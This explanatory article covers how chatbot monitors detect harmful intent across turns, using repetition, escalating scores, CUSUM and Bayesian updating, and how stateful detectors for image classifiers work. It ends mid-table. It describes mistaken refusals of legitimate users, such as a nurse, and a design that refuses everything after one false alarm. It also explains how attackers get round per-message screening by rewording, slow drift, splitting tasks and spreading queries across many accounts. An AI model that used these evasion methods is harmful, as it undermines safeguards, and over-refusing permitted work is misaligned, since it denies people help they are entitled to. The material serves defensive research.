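# Repeated rephrasing and rising risk in chatbot conversations as signs of harmful intent

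## What repetition and escalation can reveal that a single message cannot

Companies that run chatbots forbid some uses, such as getting help with building a weapon or stalking someone, and train the underlying language models to refuse such requests. After a refusal, someone who wants the forbidden help will often try again, either by rewording the same request or by starting with something harmless and moving toward the request over several messages. Researchers call any attempt to get a model to give help that its rules forbid a jailbreak. An attempt that runs over several messages leaves a pattern that a monitoring system can measure, and some systems then apply a stricter standard to the user's next message. But people with ordinary purposes also reword and sharpen their questions, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of what a user wants.

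Here, a turn is one message in a conversation, a user turn is a message the user wrote, and a session is a whole conversation between a user and a chatbot.

### From a message to a decision

Screening usually begins with a classifier, a model that scores text. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation of a free classifier for developers, lists thirteen categories of harm, including violence, self-harm and advice on illicit acts. The classifier gives each category a separate risk score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means more confidence that the content belongs in that category. In the documentation's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and close to zero for everything else. The system then flags or blocks any content that scores at or above a detection threshold.

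Developers choose the threshold for a flag and what happens after one. The screening tool in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* returns a score without blocking anything, and the developer can then block, retry or call in a human reviewer. OpenAI likewise tells developers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic blocks, and warns that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. If a developer scores whole conversations, a user may therefore look riskier because of what the chatbot wrote.

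The chatbot's model may also refuse a message that the classifier let through. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI trained its earlier models to either comply fully or refuse fully, depending on the prompt, but trained GPT-5 to help as much as safety limits allow. Some refusals are now partial, so a program that counts refusals has to recognise a polite, partial answer as one.

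### What a score for one message leaves out

Suppose a user's fifth message scores 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7. A system that scores each message alone lets it through, even if the previous four messages were refused versions of the same request. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines this failure by three conditions: the session as a whole breaks the rules, every turn scored alone stays below the threshold, and a score that included the earlier turns would have crossed its own threshold. The last condition excludes sessions whose history also lacks usable evidence.

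A stateful detector uses earlier turns as well as the current one. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form for such a detector. After each turn, it estimates the probability that the conversation so far is a jailbreak, and it raises an alert the first time the estimate reaches the threshold.

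Developers who don't screen the whole conversation have mundane reasons. AWS's *Concepts* treats the message as the basic unit of evaluation, though a developer may submit a whole sequence. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building applications on language models, has a setting that screens only the latest user message, which its documentation says improves performance and lowers cost. Sometimes the cause is an oversight. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a report in the issue tracker for the website software Drupal, describes two filters that received the full chat history but examined only the last entry.

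Even when the user is not an attacker, a single message often contains only part of the request. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) measured how the vocabulary of users' requests builds up over a session. In 30.1% of the study's commercial conversations and 48.7% of those from PRISM, a research collection, no single user turn contained more than half of the session's distinct content words. In commercial conversations with at least five user turns, the first turn contained a median of 24.5% of that vocabulary, and the first three together contained a median of 57.1%. The study measured vocabulary rather than risk, so these figures do not show how often harm builds up in the same way.

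### Rephrasing, escalation and the divided task

Near-identical rephrasing means that a user repeats an earlier request with small changes of wording. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, detects this with a rule that doesn't require a language model. A program lists every run of three consecutive words in two neighbouring user messages, then divides the number of runs they share by the number of distinct runs across both. If the result exceeds 0.5 for three consecutive pairs, which takes four messages in a row, the rule counts the user as repeating. It ignores messages shorter than 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

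The rule is stricter than it sounds. A 20-word message contains 18 such runs. Changing one word in the middle breaks three of them, so the two versions share 15 of their 21 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.71. Changing two words that are well apart leaves 12 shared runs out of 24, a similarity of exactly 0.5, and the pair no longer counts.

Sending near copies makes sense because a model's replies vary between attempts. Corll cites a finding by Yang and colleagues that jailbreaks over several turns are roughly equivalent to retrying a single-message attack, and that the chance of success rises toward a ceiling with more attempts. Refusal persistence is the broader behaviour of repeating a request the model has refused, in the same framing or a new one. Hu and colleagues describe attackers who present the refused request again as a bureaucratic matter, a hypothetical or an emotional appeal.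 These versions may have almost no three-word sequences in common.

An escalating trajectory is a sequence of turns in which the measured risk rises. Corll requires strictly rising scores over at least the last three turns, so 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 qualifies and 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 does not. Hu and colleagues distinguish conversations that open with a harmful request and grow more specific from conversations that open on a benign topic and drift over 6 to 34 turns. In a slow drift, it is hard to tell where the change happened, and the scores may stay flat for most of the session.

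Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts produces neither repetition nor escalation. Each question is new, so the wording does not repeat, and each looks innocent, so the risk scores need not rise. The evidence is in what the answers provide when combined, so a system must track content across turns to find it. Mishra and colleagues accordingly list fragmentation separately from repeated reframing and drifting intent, though they say they have not yet established that their categories are mutually exclusive.

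### Two conversations of the same shape

In an invented conversation, a man asks a chatbot how he could read his former girlfriend's messages without her noticing. The chatbot refuses. He sends the same question again, adding that he only needs the general idea. After a second refusal, he repeats the question and names the app she uses. After a third, he asks which method she would be least likely to discover.

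In the other, a hospital nurse asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can take in a day before it becomes dangerous. The chatbot mistakenly refuses because the question resembles one that a person at risk of self-harm might ask. She asks again, adding that she is asking for a patient. After a second refusal she repeats the question with the name of the drug, and after a third she asks at what amount the ward should call the poison centre.

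Suppose the classifier scores the four messages 0.35, 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58 in both cases, under a different category for each case. No message reaches the threshold of 0.7. Both users were refused three times and kept most of their wording, and their scores rose with each message. A rule that uses only repetition and rising scores must flag both sessions or neither.

A detector can use the difference in subject matter, but that is not enough, because someone planning to hurt herself could type the nurse's exact words, including the part about the patient. In its published guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic considers a user who claims to be a nurse and says she will ask about medications and overdoses. The model cannot verify the claim, so it risks being unhelpful and paternalistic if it withholds the answer, and harming a vulnerable person if it gives it. Anthropic thinks the model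 should answer with care unless the conversation or the instructions of the business deploying it make the claim implausible or otherwise call for caution.

### Persistence, harmful request, harmful intent

Three claims are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that a user keeps asking for something, that the request is harmful, and that the user means harm.

A user's persistence is almost directly observable. The detector has the messages, their order and the chatbot's replies, and it can calculate how much the wording overlaps. Judgement is needed when the wording changes a good deal, because it may be unclear whether the request is still the same.

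The classifier infers that the request is harmful from the text and its training examples. Rising scores describe the classifier's output, and the classifier can err in the same direction four times in a row. But the judgment that a request is harmful does not depend on the person's motives. Anthropic wants its models to withhold real help toward chemical or biological weapons even from a user who is probably doing vaccine research, because the potential harm from being wrong is too great. A service can refuse for that reason without accusing the user of bad intent.

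A user's intent is harder to identify. OpenAI gives the example of a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone preparing for a holiday, a pupil with a school project or a person building explosives. Labels in training data do not resolve this ambiguity. Hu and colleagues note that some datasets mark a conversation as a jailbreak when the user makes a malicious attempt, while others do so only when the assistant produces disallowed content. The labels in their own training set depend on whether the user manipulated the assistant into writing harmful content. A detector trained on such labels learns what successful attacks look like, but its training data does not record users' purposes.

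### Counting errors

Corll reports a full set of counts from a test of a fixed scoring rule, with each session counted as one case. Corll composed nearly all the attacks from phrases in a public collection of adversarial prompts and took nearly all the harmless sessions from logs of real ChatGPT conversations.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack sessions | 534 | 54 | 588 |
| Harmless sessions | 121 | 9,945 | 10,066 |

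Recall is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, here 534 of 588, or 90.8%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 121 of 10,066, or 1.2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 534 of 655, or 81.5%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, 588 of 10,654, or 5.5%.

Precision depends on the base rate, and in a test the researcher sets the base rate. The 81.5% figure holds only where about one session in eighteen is an attack, though Corll takes it as a sign that the patterns are specific enough for production use. If one session in a thousand were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give about 900 correct flags and 12,000 false ones per million sessions, a precision of 7%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point using a disease that affects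 one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Comparing published precision figures can therefore mislead. Hu and colleagues report a precision of 95.9%, well above Corll's, but their false positive rate of 2.8% is more than twice Corll's. Jailbreaks made up 41.7% of their test conversations. If only one conversation in a thousand were a jailbreak, their precision would fall to about 3%.

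Their detector is not necessarily worse, because the false positive rate depends on which harmless cases a researcher includes. Corll kept only real conversations in which every turn was labeled non-toxic. Hu and colleagues added hard negatives, which are harmless conversations that resemble attacks because they grow more complex and include polite follow-up questions. Mishra and colleagues went further and matched 600 harmful sessions with 600 "benign twins" on the same topics, all eight user turns long. A low false positive rate on everyday chat is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would treat the nurse.

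The underlying classifier scores are also uneven across categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a measure of how precise the classifier remains as recall rises, where 1 is perfect. The classifier reaches 0.950 for sexual content and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. Part of that difference may come from how common each category was in the test data, but it is still a reason not to interpret the same rise in score the same way in every category.

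Finally, every rate needs a stated unit, such as users or messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A user with one worrying message counts once, however many unremarkable messages they also send. For suicide, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but this comparison is less exact because the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure includes only explicit ones.

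The chance of a false flag similarly grows with the unit being judged. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and its errors are independent, a session of ten user turns has a 1% chance of at least one false flag, and a person who sends 200 messages in a week has an 18% chance. Recall also changes with the unit. A detector that catches only the last message of a five-message attack has found a fifth of the harmful messages but all of the harmful sessions. Real errors are correlated, however. A classifier that misreads the nurse's question once will probably misread her rewording, so false flags fall on fewer people but hit each of them several times, and a detector that adds up flags will rank those people among its most suspicious.

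## How repeated weak evidence should be added up

The nurse's four messages scored 0.35, 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58, and a monitoring system has to turn those numbers into one decision about her session. The obvious method is to average them, perhaps with more weight on the later messages.

### The ceiling on an average

A weighted average of message scores cannot measure persistence because it cannot exceed the highest score in the session. If no score is above M, each score times its weight is at most M times that weight, so the sum of these products divided by the sum of the weights is also at most M. If all the scores are equal, the average is that score, whether the session has two messages or two hundred. Corll calls this limit the weighted-average ceiling.

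With a threshold of 0.7, a user could therefore send any number of messages that score 0.69 without triggering a flag. Corll wrote nine attack conversations by hand to test this effect. In five of them, every user message matched a suspicious pattern, yet the averages fell between 0.3 and 0.5. The weights in that test rose evenly from 1 for the first message to 2 for the last. With those weights, the nurse's session would score 0.48, less than her last message scored alone.

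Corll slightly overstates the problem by equating a session full of suspicious messages with an otherwise clean session that contains one. If three messages score zero and the fourth scores 0.5, the weighted average is only 0.17. The average rises with the proportion of suspicious messages, but not with their number. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would flag a user who sent twenty messages at 0.5, but also every user who sent one such message and left. Corll's replacement formula has some of the same weakness, because its main bonus for persistence depends on the share of suspicious messages and is no larger for twenty out of twenty than for two out of two.

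### A running total

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running total. After each message the system adds the new score, subtracts a fixed allowance, and sets the total to zero if it has become negative:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the score of message t, k is the allowance, and S_t is the total after that message, starting from zero. The system raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit h. With k = 0.2 and h = 0.6, a session whose scores climb from 0.10 to 0.50 goes like this:

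| Message | Score | Score needed for an alarm | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.65, alarm |

The third column shows the lowest score that would raise an alarm at message t, which is h + k − S_(t−1) when the formula is rearranged. The first message must score at least 0.80, but by the fifth message 0.45 is enough. CUSUM is therefore a form of adaptive threshold, a detection threshold that changes with the user's earlier behavior.

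CUSUM responds to how far the scores exceed the allowance and for how long, not to whether they rise. The scores in this example rise, but the same five scores in reverse order would raise an alarm at the third message. A developer who thinks escalation is informative in itself therefore has to add a separate rule for it.

That also makes the allowance risky to set. A harmless conversation might score a steady 0.30, perhaps because it concerns medicines. Each message then adds 0.10 to the total, which reaches 0.6 and triggers an alarm at the sixth message. Any harmless conversation that stays above the allowance will do the same if it lasts long enough. Raising the allowance, k, to 0.35 would prevent any alarm for this user, but the total in the escalating session would then be only 0.25 after five messages. If that user kept sending messages that scored 0.50, the alarm would come at the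 eighth message. With the original settings, the nurse and the man who wants to read his former girlfriend's messages both trigger an alarm at their third message.

### What the optimality proofs assume

CUSUM comes from factory inspection. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes how Walter Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when the latest measurement fell outside fixed limits. Such a chart ignores earlier measurements, like a classifier that scores each message alone, and can be slow to detect a small change. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed accumulating the evidence from past measurements.

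Page wanted a practical method, and the proofs that it was a good one came later. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains the two quantities he used in 1971: the average time before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the expected delay in detecting a real change in the worst case. A developer can move h to improve one, but this worsens the other. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) explains that any detection policy may give false alarms, and that trying too hard to avoid them leads to a long delay. Lorden proved that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it achieves the shortest delay exactly, for any chosen average time to a false alarm.

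The standard versions of these results assume that measurements are independent and follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. They also assume that the system adds up log-likelihood ratios, and a raw classifier score is not a log-likelihood ratio. A chatbot user's messages depend on one another and on the replies, and nobody knows the distribution of scores for an attacker who is adjusting to the detector.

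Conversations are also short. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) warns that the usual criteria may not suit a temporary change if detecting it after it has ended is unacceptable. An alarm that comes after the chatbot has given the forbidden help has lost most of its value, even if the detector's average delay over thousands of observations is short.

In an experiment on chatbot conversations, the benefit of CUSUM was more modest than the theorems suggest. In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a detector that takes a risk score from a language model's internal activity at each turn and feeds it into CUSUM. They tested it on attacks that averaged about five turns and on harmless conversations that another model wrote on the same topics. The full detector caught 88.7% of attack sessions and wrongly flagged 7.9% of harmless ones. Without CUSUM, the detector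 caught 93.8% and wrongly flagged 13.8%, and it warned earlier, on average 1.49 turns before the model complied, compared with 1.11 for the full detector.

In this test, CUSUM mainly made the detector more cautious. On balance, it did not find attacks that the rest of the system missed. The two versions had different false positive rates, so the test does not settle which is better. Yan and colleagues set the allowance at the average score for harmless conversations. The total therefore has no downward drift in a harmless session, and chance fluctuations can raise it if the session is long. For a simple shift in the average score, the theory puts the allowance halfway between the harmless and harmful averages.

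### How earlier evidence lowers the threshold

CUSUM specifies a procedure for adding up scores, but it does not explain how much suspicion a given score deserves. Bayes' rule does. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper he wrote during the Second World War, states it in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, which Turing calls the factor, is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. In his example, the theory is that a man died of heart failure, and the prior odds are 1 to 4. Made-up statistics give a factor of about 2.7 for the man dying in bed, about 2.4 for his father having died of heart failure and about 10 for his sleeping on the ground floor. Together these factors multiply the odds by 64, to 16 to 1 in favour.

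Suppose that one session in a thousand is harmful, so the prior odds are 1 to 999, and that the system should flag a session once harm is more likely than not. The first message can then trigger a flag only if its likelihood ratio is above 999, which is very high for one message. Even a flag from Corll's rule, which examines a whole session, has a likelihood ratio of only about 76 (its recall divided by its false positive rate).

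Suppose instead that a classifier marks 40% of messages in harmful sessions and 2% of messages in harmless ones. A mark then has a ratio of 40 to 2, or 20. After one mark the odds are 20 to 999, about 1 to 50, so the next piece of evidence needs a ratio of only about 50 to bring them to even. In general, the ratio a new message needs is 1 divided by the odds after the earlier evidence. This is the argument for an adaptive threshold. The standard of proof for the session stays at even odds, but a new message needs to supply less evidence when earlier messages have already supplied some.

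An operator can choose a threshold other than even odds. If it considers a missed harmful session nine times as bad as a wrongly flagged harmless one, it should flag at odds of 1 to 9, and a first message would then need a likelihood ratio of 111. A penalty as serious as closing an account would require odds well above even.

Turing preferred to add logarithms, which gives the same answer as multiplying ratios. He measured evidence in decibans, and a ratio's value in decibans is ten times its base-10 logarithm. A ratio of 20 is 13 decibans and prior odds of 1 to 999 are −30, so one mark reduces the evidence needed to reach even odds from 30 decibans to 17. Like CUSUM, this method keeps a running sum and compares it with a limit.

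A classifier's score can be converted to a likelihood ratio if the score is a reliable probability. If half of the messages used to calibrate the classifier were harmful, a score of 0.95 gives a ratio of 19, and a score of 0.30 gives a ratio of 0.43, which counts against harm. In a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.2, a score of 0.30 counts toward harm instead. Neither treatment is right in general, because many classifiers' scores are not reliable probabilities. A developer has to calculate the ratio from how often messages in harmful and harmless sessions score near 0.30.

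Under Bayes' rule, evidence can also lower the odds that a session is harmful. Corll names Bayesian updating as a model for accumulating risk but describes the evidence as moving belief steadily toward the hypothesis. In the example, the classifier leaves unmarked 60% of messages in harmful sessions and 98% of those in harmless ones, so each unmarked message multiplies the odds by about 0.61. After ten unmarked messages in a row, the likelihood ratio needed from later messages to flag the session rises from 999 to about 135,000.

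An attacker could exploit that by chatting harmlessly for a while first. CUSUM prevents this by never letting the total fall below zero. Albert Shiryaev's rule, which Veeravalli and Banerjee also present, prevents it using Bayes' rule. Before each message, the system adds a small probability that a harmless session has just become harmful. If that probability is one in a thousand, the odds of harmful intent before the next message can never be lower than 1 to 999, however innocent the conversation has been. Shiryaev proved that his rule has the shortest average delay in detecting a change for a given probability of false alarm, again for independent measurements from known distributions.

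### Copies of a message and copies of an error

If a second mark is independent of the first, it multiplies the odds by another 20, raising them to 400 to 999. Further evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5 would then make the odds even, and a third independent mark would bring them to about 8 to 1 in favour of harm.

Independence here means that, among harmless sessions, a mark on the first message does not make a mark on the second more likely, and that the same is true among harmful sessions. Near-identical rephrasing breaks this condition because a classifier that makes a mistake on the nurse's question tends to repeat it on the reworded version.

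The correct calculation uses the likelihood ratio of the second mark given that the first has occurred. If the classifier always treats a copy as it treated the original, the second mark is certain in both kinds of session, so its ratio is 1 and the requirement stays at about 50. A detector that multiplies the ratios as if the marks were independent will reach odds of 8 to 1 that the nurse has harmful intent after three copies of one mistake, when the correct odds are still about 1 to 50. If the classifier instead marks the copy again in 95% of harmful sessions and 80% of harmless ones, the second mark has a ratio of about 1.2 and lowers the requirement only to 42. How often errors repeat depends on the classifier and on how much the user changes the wording, so a developer would have to measure it.

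Messages can be dependent even when they are not copies. Turing had a similar problem when he scored possible keys for a cipher letter by letter and multiplied the factors for letters in the same column. He wrote that assuming independence is "not quite correct, but is a useful approximation". If the key being tested is wrong, one other key produced all the letters in that column, so the first letter gives some information about the second.

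Harmless users are a mixture in the same way. Suppose 4% of them work in fields where the classifier marks half of all messages, and it never marks messages from the other 96%. On average it still marks 2% of harmless messages. But a harmless user who has received one mark must belong to the 4%, so the chance of a second mark is 50%. If the chance in a harmful session is still 40%, the second mark has a ratio of 0.8 and is slight evidence that the session is harmless. The example is extreme, but the nurse does ask about dangerous doses all day, and each new question can add to her total for the same reason as the last one. A detector could reduce this error by comparing her with other harmless users who discuss the same subject.

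The test introduced in Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) depends on the same condition. It multiplies likelihood ratios as observations arrive and stops when the product crosses an upper or lower limit. It usually needs fewer observations than a test of fixed length. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* article "Sequential analysis" states that advantage for independent observations and two simple hypotheses, each of which specifies the probabilities completely. "This user is harmless" is not a simple hypothesis, because it covers nurses, novelists and people asking for recipes.

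### What the act of repeating adds

The user's decision to send a second message may be evidence even if the message itself adds none. The ratio for that decision is the probability of repeating in a harmful session divided by the probability of repeating in a harmless one. Suppose, with invented figures, that after a refusal 60% of users in harmful sessions ask again and 20% of users in harmless sessions do. Repetition then has a ratio of 3 and lowers the requirement from 50 to about 17, which helps but is far from enough for a flag. If 50% of users in harmless sessions ask again after a refusal, the ratio is 1.2 and the requirement is still about 42.

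Harmful users who repeat a refused request must be compared with harmless users whom the chatbot has also refused. Most harmless users are never refused, so hardly any of them repeat a refused request. Suppose the chatbot refuses every harmful session but only one harmless session in a hundred. If the likelihood ratio for repeating a request is 3 among refused sessions, it would be 300 across all sessions. The extra factor of 100 comes from the refusal. The chatbot usually refuses because of the same words that the classifier has already flagged, so a detector that includes both the refusal and the classifier's result counts the same evidence twice.

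When a user stops asking after a refusal, that is evidence against harmful intent. With the same invented figures, 40% of refused users in harmful sessions stop asking, compared with 80% in harmless ones. Stopping therefore has a ratio of 0.5, and the requirement should double from 50 to 100. A system that lowers its threshold after a repeated request should also raise it when the user moves on.

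Corll's rule gives repetition much more weight than these figures would justify. Its bonus for several near-identical messages in a row equals the detection threshold, so repetition alone is enough to trigger a block. If one session in a thousand is harmful and a block requires a 50% chance that the session is harmful, the bonus is justified only if such repetition is about a thousand times more common in harmful sessions than in harmless ones.

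### Twenty chances to be wrong

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, about 18% of harmless 20-message sessions will receive at least one false flag (1 − 0.99^20).

If the errors are fully correlated, the classifier is either right about all 20 messages or wrong about all of them, and the share of harmless sessions that receive a false flag stays at 1%. Real sessions fall between full correlation and independence. Suppose the 20 messages are five different requests, each worded four ways, and the classifier treats all versions of a request alike. It then has five independent chances to be wrong, and about 5% of harmless sessions receive a false flag.

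Correlation also lowers recall. A classifier that catches 40% of harmful messages would catch at least one of five independent attempts 92% of the time. If the five attempts are so alike that the classifier either catches them all or misses them all, the figure stays at 40%. A developer who assumes independence will therefore overestimate both how many harmless sessions get flagged and how many persistent attackers the system catches.

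The simplest correction is a stricter standard for each message. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1% over 20 independent messages, the system may wrongly flag only about 0.05% of them, and the higher threshold will miss more attacks. Multiplying likelihood ratios works better. In the earlier example, a harmless message has a 2% chance of multiplying the product by 20 and a 98% chance of multiplying it by 0.61, so on average it leaves the product unchanged. The average product across harmless sessions therefore stays at 1, no matter how many messages they contain. Kolmogorov's inequality, which Veeravalli and Banerjee include among the tools for setting thresholds, then guarantees that at most one harmless session in 1,000 will ever reach a product of 1,000, even if the system checks after every message.

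The guarantee fails if the ratios are wrong. Suppose a classifier marks three copies of one message and the system multiplies three ratios of 20 to get 8,000. If the marks are fully correlated, this happens in 2% of harmless sessions in which the user sends three copies, which is twenty times the guaranteed limit. CUSUM lacks this guarantee even with correct ratios, because it returns to zero after innocent messages and starts accumulating again. Over a long enough run of harmless messages, it will almost always raise a false alarm, so its false alarms are measured by the average time until one occurs.

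How much a false alarm harms the user depends on whether the system can recover. After the alarm in the CUSUM example, one message that scores 0.05 brings the total back under the limit, and four more like it bring the total to zero. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, once it refuses a message, refuses everything that follows in the session without evaluating it. That system scores the current message from 1 to 5, adds an amount for suspicious history, and adds a further penalty if three successive totals do not fall, even if they stay flat.

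Ma and colleagues argue that later messages probably continue the same attack, and that evaluating them again would only give the attacker more chances to find an evasive wording. They accept that this prioritizes preventing missed attacks over recovering from false alarms. Under such a rule, a single false alarm is permanent. If each message independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of harmless users who send 20 messages would lose the chatbot's help for the rest of the session.

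## The precedent: detecting runs of similar queries to image classifiers

Repetition is strong evidence of an attack only where harmless users rarely repeat themselves. Researchers first used it to protect image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories such as "dog" or "stop sign", because harmless users seemed to have little reason to send the same picture repeatedly.

Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier put a picture in the wrong category. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate which changes will work, but someone who can only submit pictures to an online service and read the answers has to search by trial and error, which often takes thousands of almost identical pictures. Defenders had struggled to tell from any one picture whether it was malicious. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed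 looking for the run of similar pictures that this search produces.

### Distance to a user's earlier pictures

Chen and colleagues' detector uses a neural network called an encoder to convert each picture into a list of 256 numbers, which the service stores under the user's account. They trained the encoder to give similar lists to a picture and a slightly rotated or brightened copy of it, and very different lists to unrelated pictures. The detector compares lists instead of raw pixels because a small rotation changes many pixels, and because storing users' pictures is a privacy risk. When a new picture arrives, the detector finds the 50 stored lists nearest to the new picture's list and averages their distances from it. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query and the service closes the account.

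Using 50 neighbours is a compromise. A higher number allows a looser threshold at the same false positive rate, but the detector cannot flag anyone until it has stored that many pictures.

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if they arrived in random order, and then ran two standard attacks. One needed an average of 325,200 queries to produce a misleading picture and triggered 6,377 flags. The other needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288 flags.

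Both attacks succeeded every time, because the test let the attacker continue after each flag, as if from a new account. Chen and colleagues therefore measure the defence by how many accounts an attacker would use up, which was at least 200 for one misleading picture. They assume that opening each account requires something, such as a valid credit card or phone number.

In both attacks, the detector raised about one flag for every 51 queries. It clears its stored pictures after each flag and needs 50 to compare with before it can flag again, so it caught these attackers almost as soon as its design allowed.

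### Fingerprints shared across accounts

Closing accounts is a weak defence against an attacker who has many. Someone who spreads the search over enough accounts may never submit 50 similar pictures from any one of them. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an attacker controls many accounts and moves to the next one after a ban. Its detector, also called Blacklight, compares each new picture with recent pictures from every account.

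To make that many comparisons quickly, Blacklight reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

1. It rounds the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, to steps of 50, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It lays the values out in a row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such runs.
3. It turns each run into a hash, a number from which nobody can work out the original values, and mixes in a secret random value so that an attacker cannot predict the result.
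4. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. It flags the picture if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match those of any one stored fingerprint.

Li and colleagues ran both detectors on CIFAR-10 against five attacks, each limited to 100,000 queries. The ranges in the table cover the five attacks.

| | Chen and colleagues' detector | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attack queries flagged | 1.0–1.8% | 68.8–99.6% |
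| Average queries up to the first flag | 52–54 | 2–28 |
| Attacks that succeed if the service rejects flagged queries | 78–100% | 0% |

The first row is weaker evidence against the detector than it appears, because a detector that starts again after each flag and then needs 50 pictures before it can flag another can flag at most one query in 51, or about 2%. Chen and colleagues designed their detector to close accounts, but the test used it to reject single queries. The test still shows what happens when closing an account fails to stop the person behind it.

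Across four image datasets (handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet), Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless queries. Li and colleagues measured that rate on test sets of 10,000 to 50,000 pictures, but they expect a real service to receive millions a day.

They chose to reject the flagged query and leave the account open, partly because a false alarm then causes a harmless user very little trouble. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, suggest an even milder response, which is to return the answer the service gave to the earlier, similar picture. The attacker learns nothing new, and a harmless user gets an answer that is probably right, because two nearly identical pictures usually belong in the same category. Their detector also keeps one store for all accounts, and they estimate that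 a million users sending 100 pictures each would fill about 191 gigabytes. It caught 99% of attacks within five queries, averaged over seven kinds of attack and five collections of pictures, but they don't include a false positive rate among the three measures they use to compare detectors.

### Why catching more attacks means more false alarms

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived a limit on what any detector of this kind can achieve. Suppose the detector treats two pictures as related when the distance between their encodings is at most τ. The false positive rate, α, is the chance that two unrelated harmless pictures are that close. Let M be the average distance between harmless pictures before encoding, and let K_L and K_U be the smallest and largest factors by which the encoder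 multiplies a distance.

The proof uses Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative exceeds a given value with a probability of at most its average divided by that value. Applied to the distance between harmless pictures, it limits how loose the threshold can be:

τ ≤ K_U × M / (1 − α)

An attacker's picture that differs from the original by a random change of size s will escape whenever s is greater than τ / K_L. Putting the two together gives a ceiling on detection:

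detection rate ≤ probability that s ≤ (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − α)

The ceiling falls if the operator demands fewer false alarms, the attacker makes larger changes, or harmless pictures are more alike.

In practice the formula is loose. Cutting α from 1% to 0.1% lowers the limit on s by less than 1%, so experiments give better evidence for the trade-off. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar detector on samples of a million pictures from each of two collections. At every threshold, catching more attack queries meant flagging more harmless ones, and the trade-off was worse when the attacker made larger changes. However, larger changes also made the answers less useful to the attacker in deciding what to try next.

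In the formula, α applies to a single pair of pictures, but a service compares each new picture with every picture in its store. If one unrelated pair in a million matches by accident, and these accidents are independent, a picture compared with a million others has a 63% chance of at least one false match. Pooling pictures from all accounts keeps an attacker from avoiding detection by using many accounts, but it also creates far more chances for false matches. Blacklight limits the size of the store by emptying it every day or two. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, an attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the next daily reset still needed about three years to complete the attack.

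Attackers who know how such detectors work have since weakened several of them, including Blacklight. In response, *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector that judges the whole sequence of queries, not just the closest match. It links each new picture to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting network. An attacker tries many variations of one picture, moves to a slightly different picture and repeats the process, so the links form a growing tree. Harmless pictures are mostly unrelated, so they stay scattered. The detector wrongly flagged only 0.04% of harmless queries, but the rate could be higher on services whose harmless users send related pictures.

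### Stills from a security camera

In normal use, a security camera connected to an image classifier submits hundreds of almost identical stills. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on this case. They built 100 sequences of each kind, with 50 pictures per sequence, and counted how many each detector flagged. "Tuned" means they adjusted Blacklight's settings for the best overall accuracy.

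| Sequences flagged out of 100 (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
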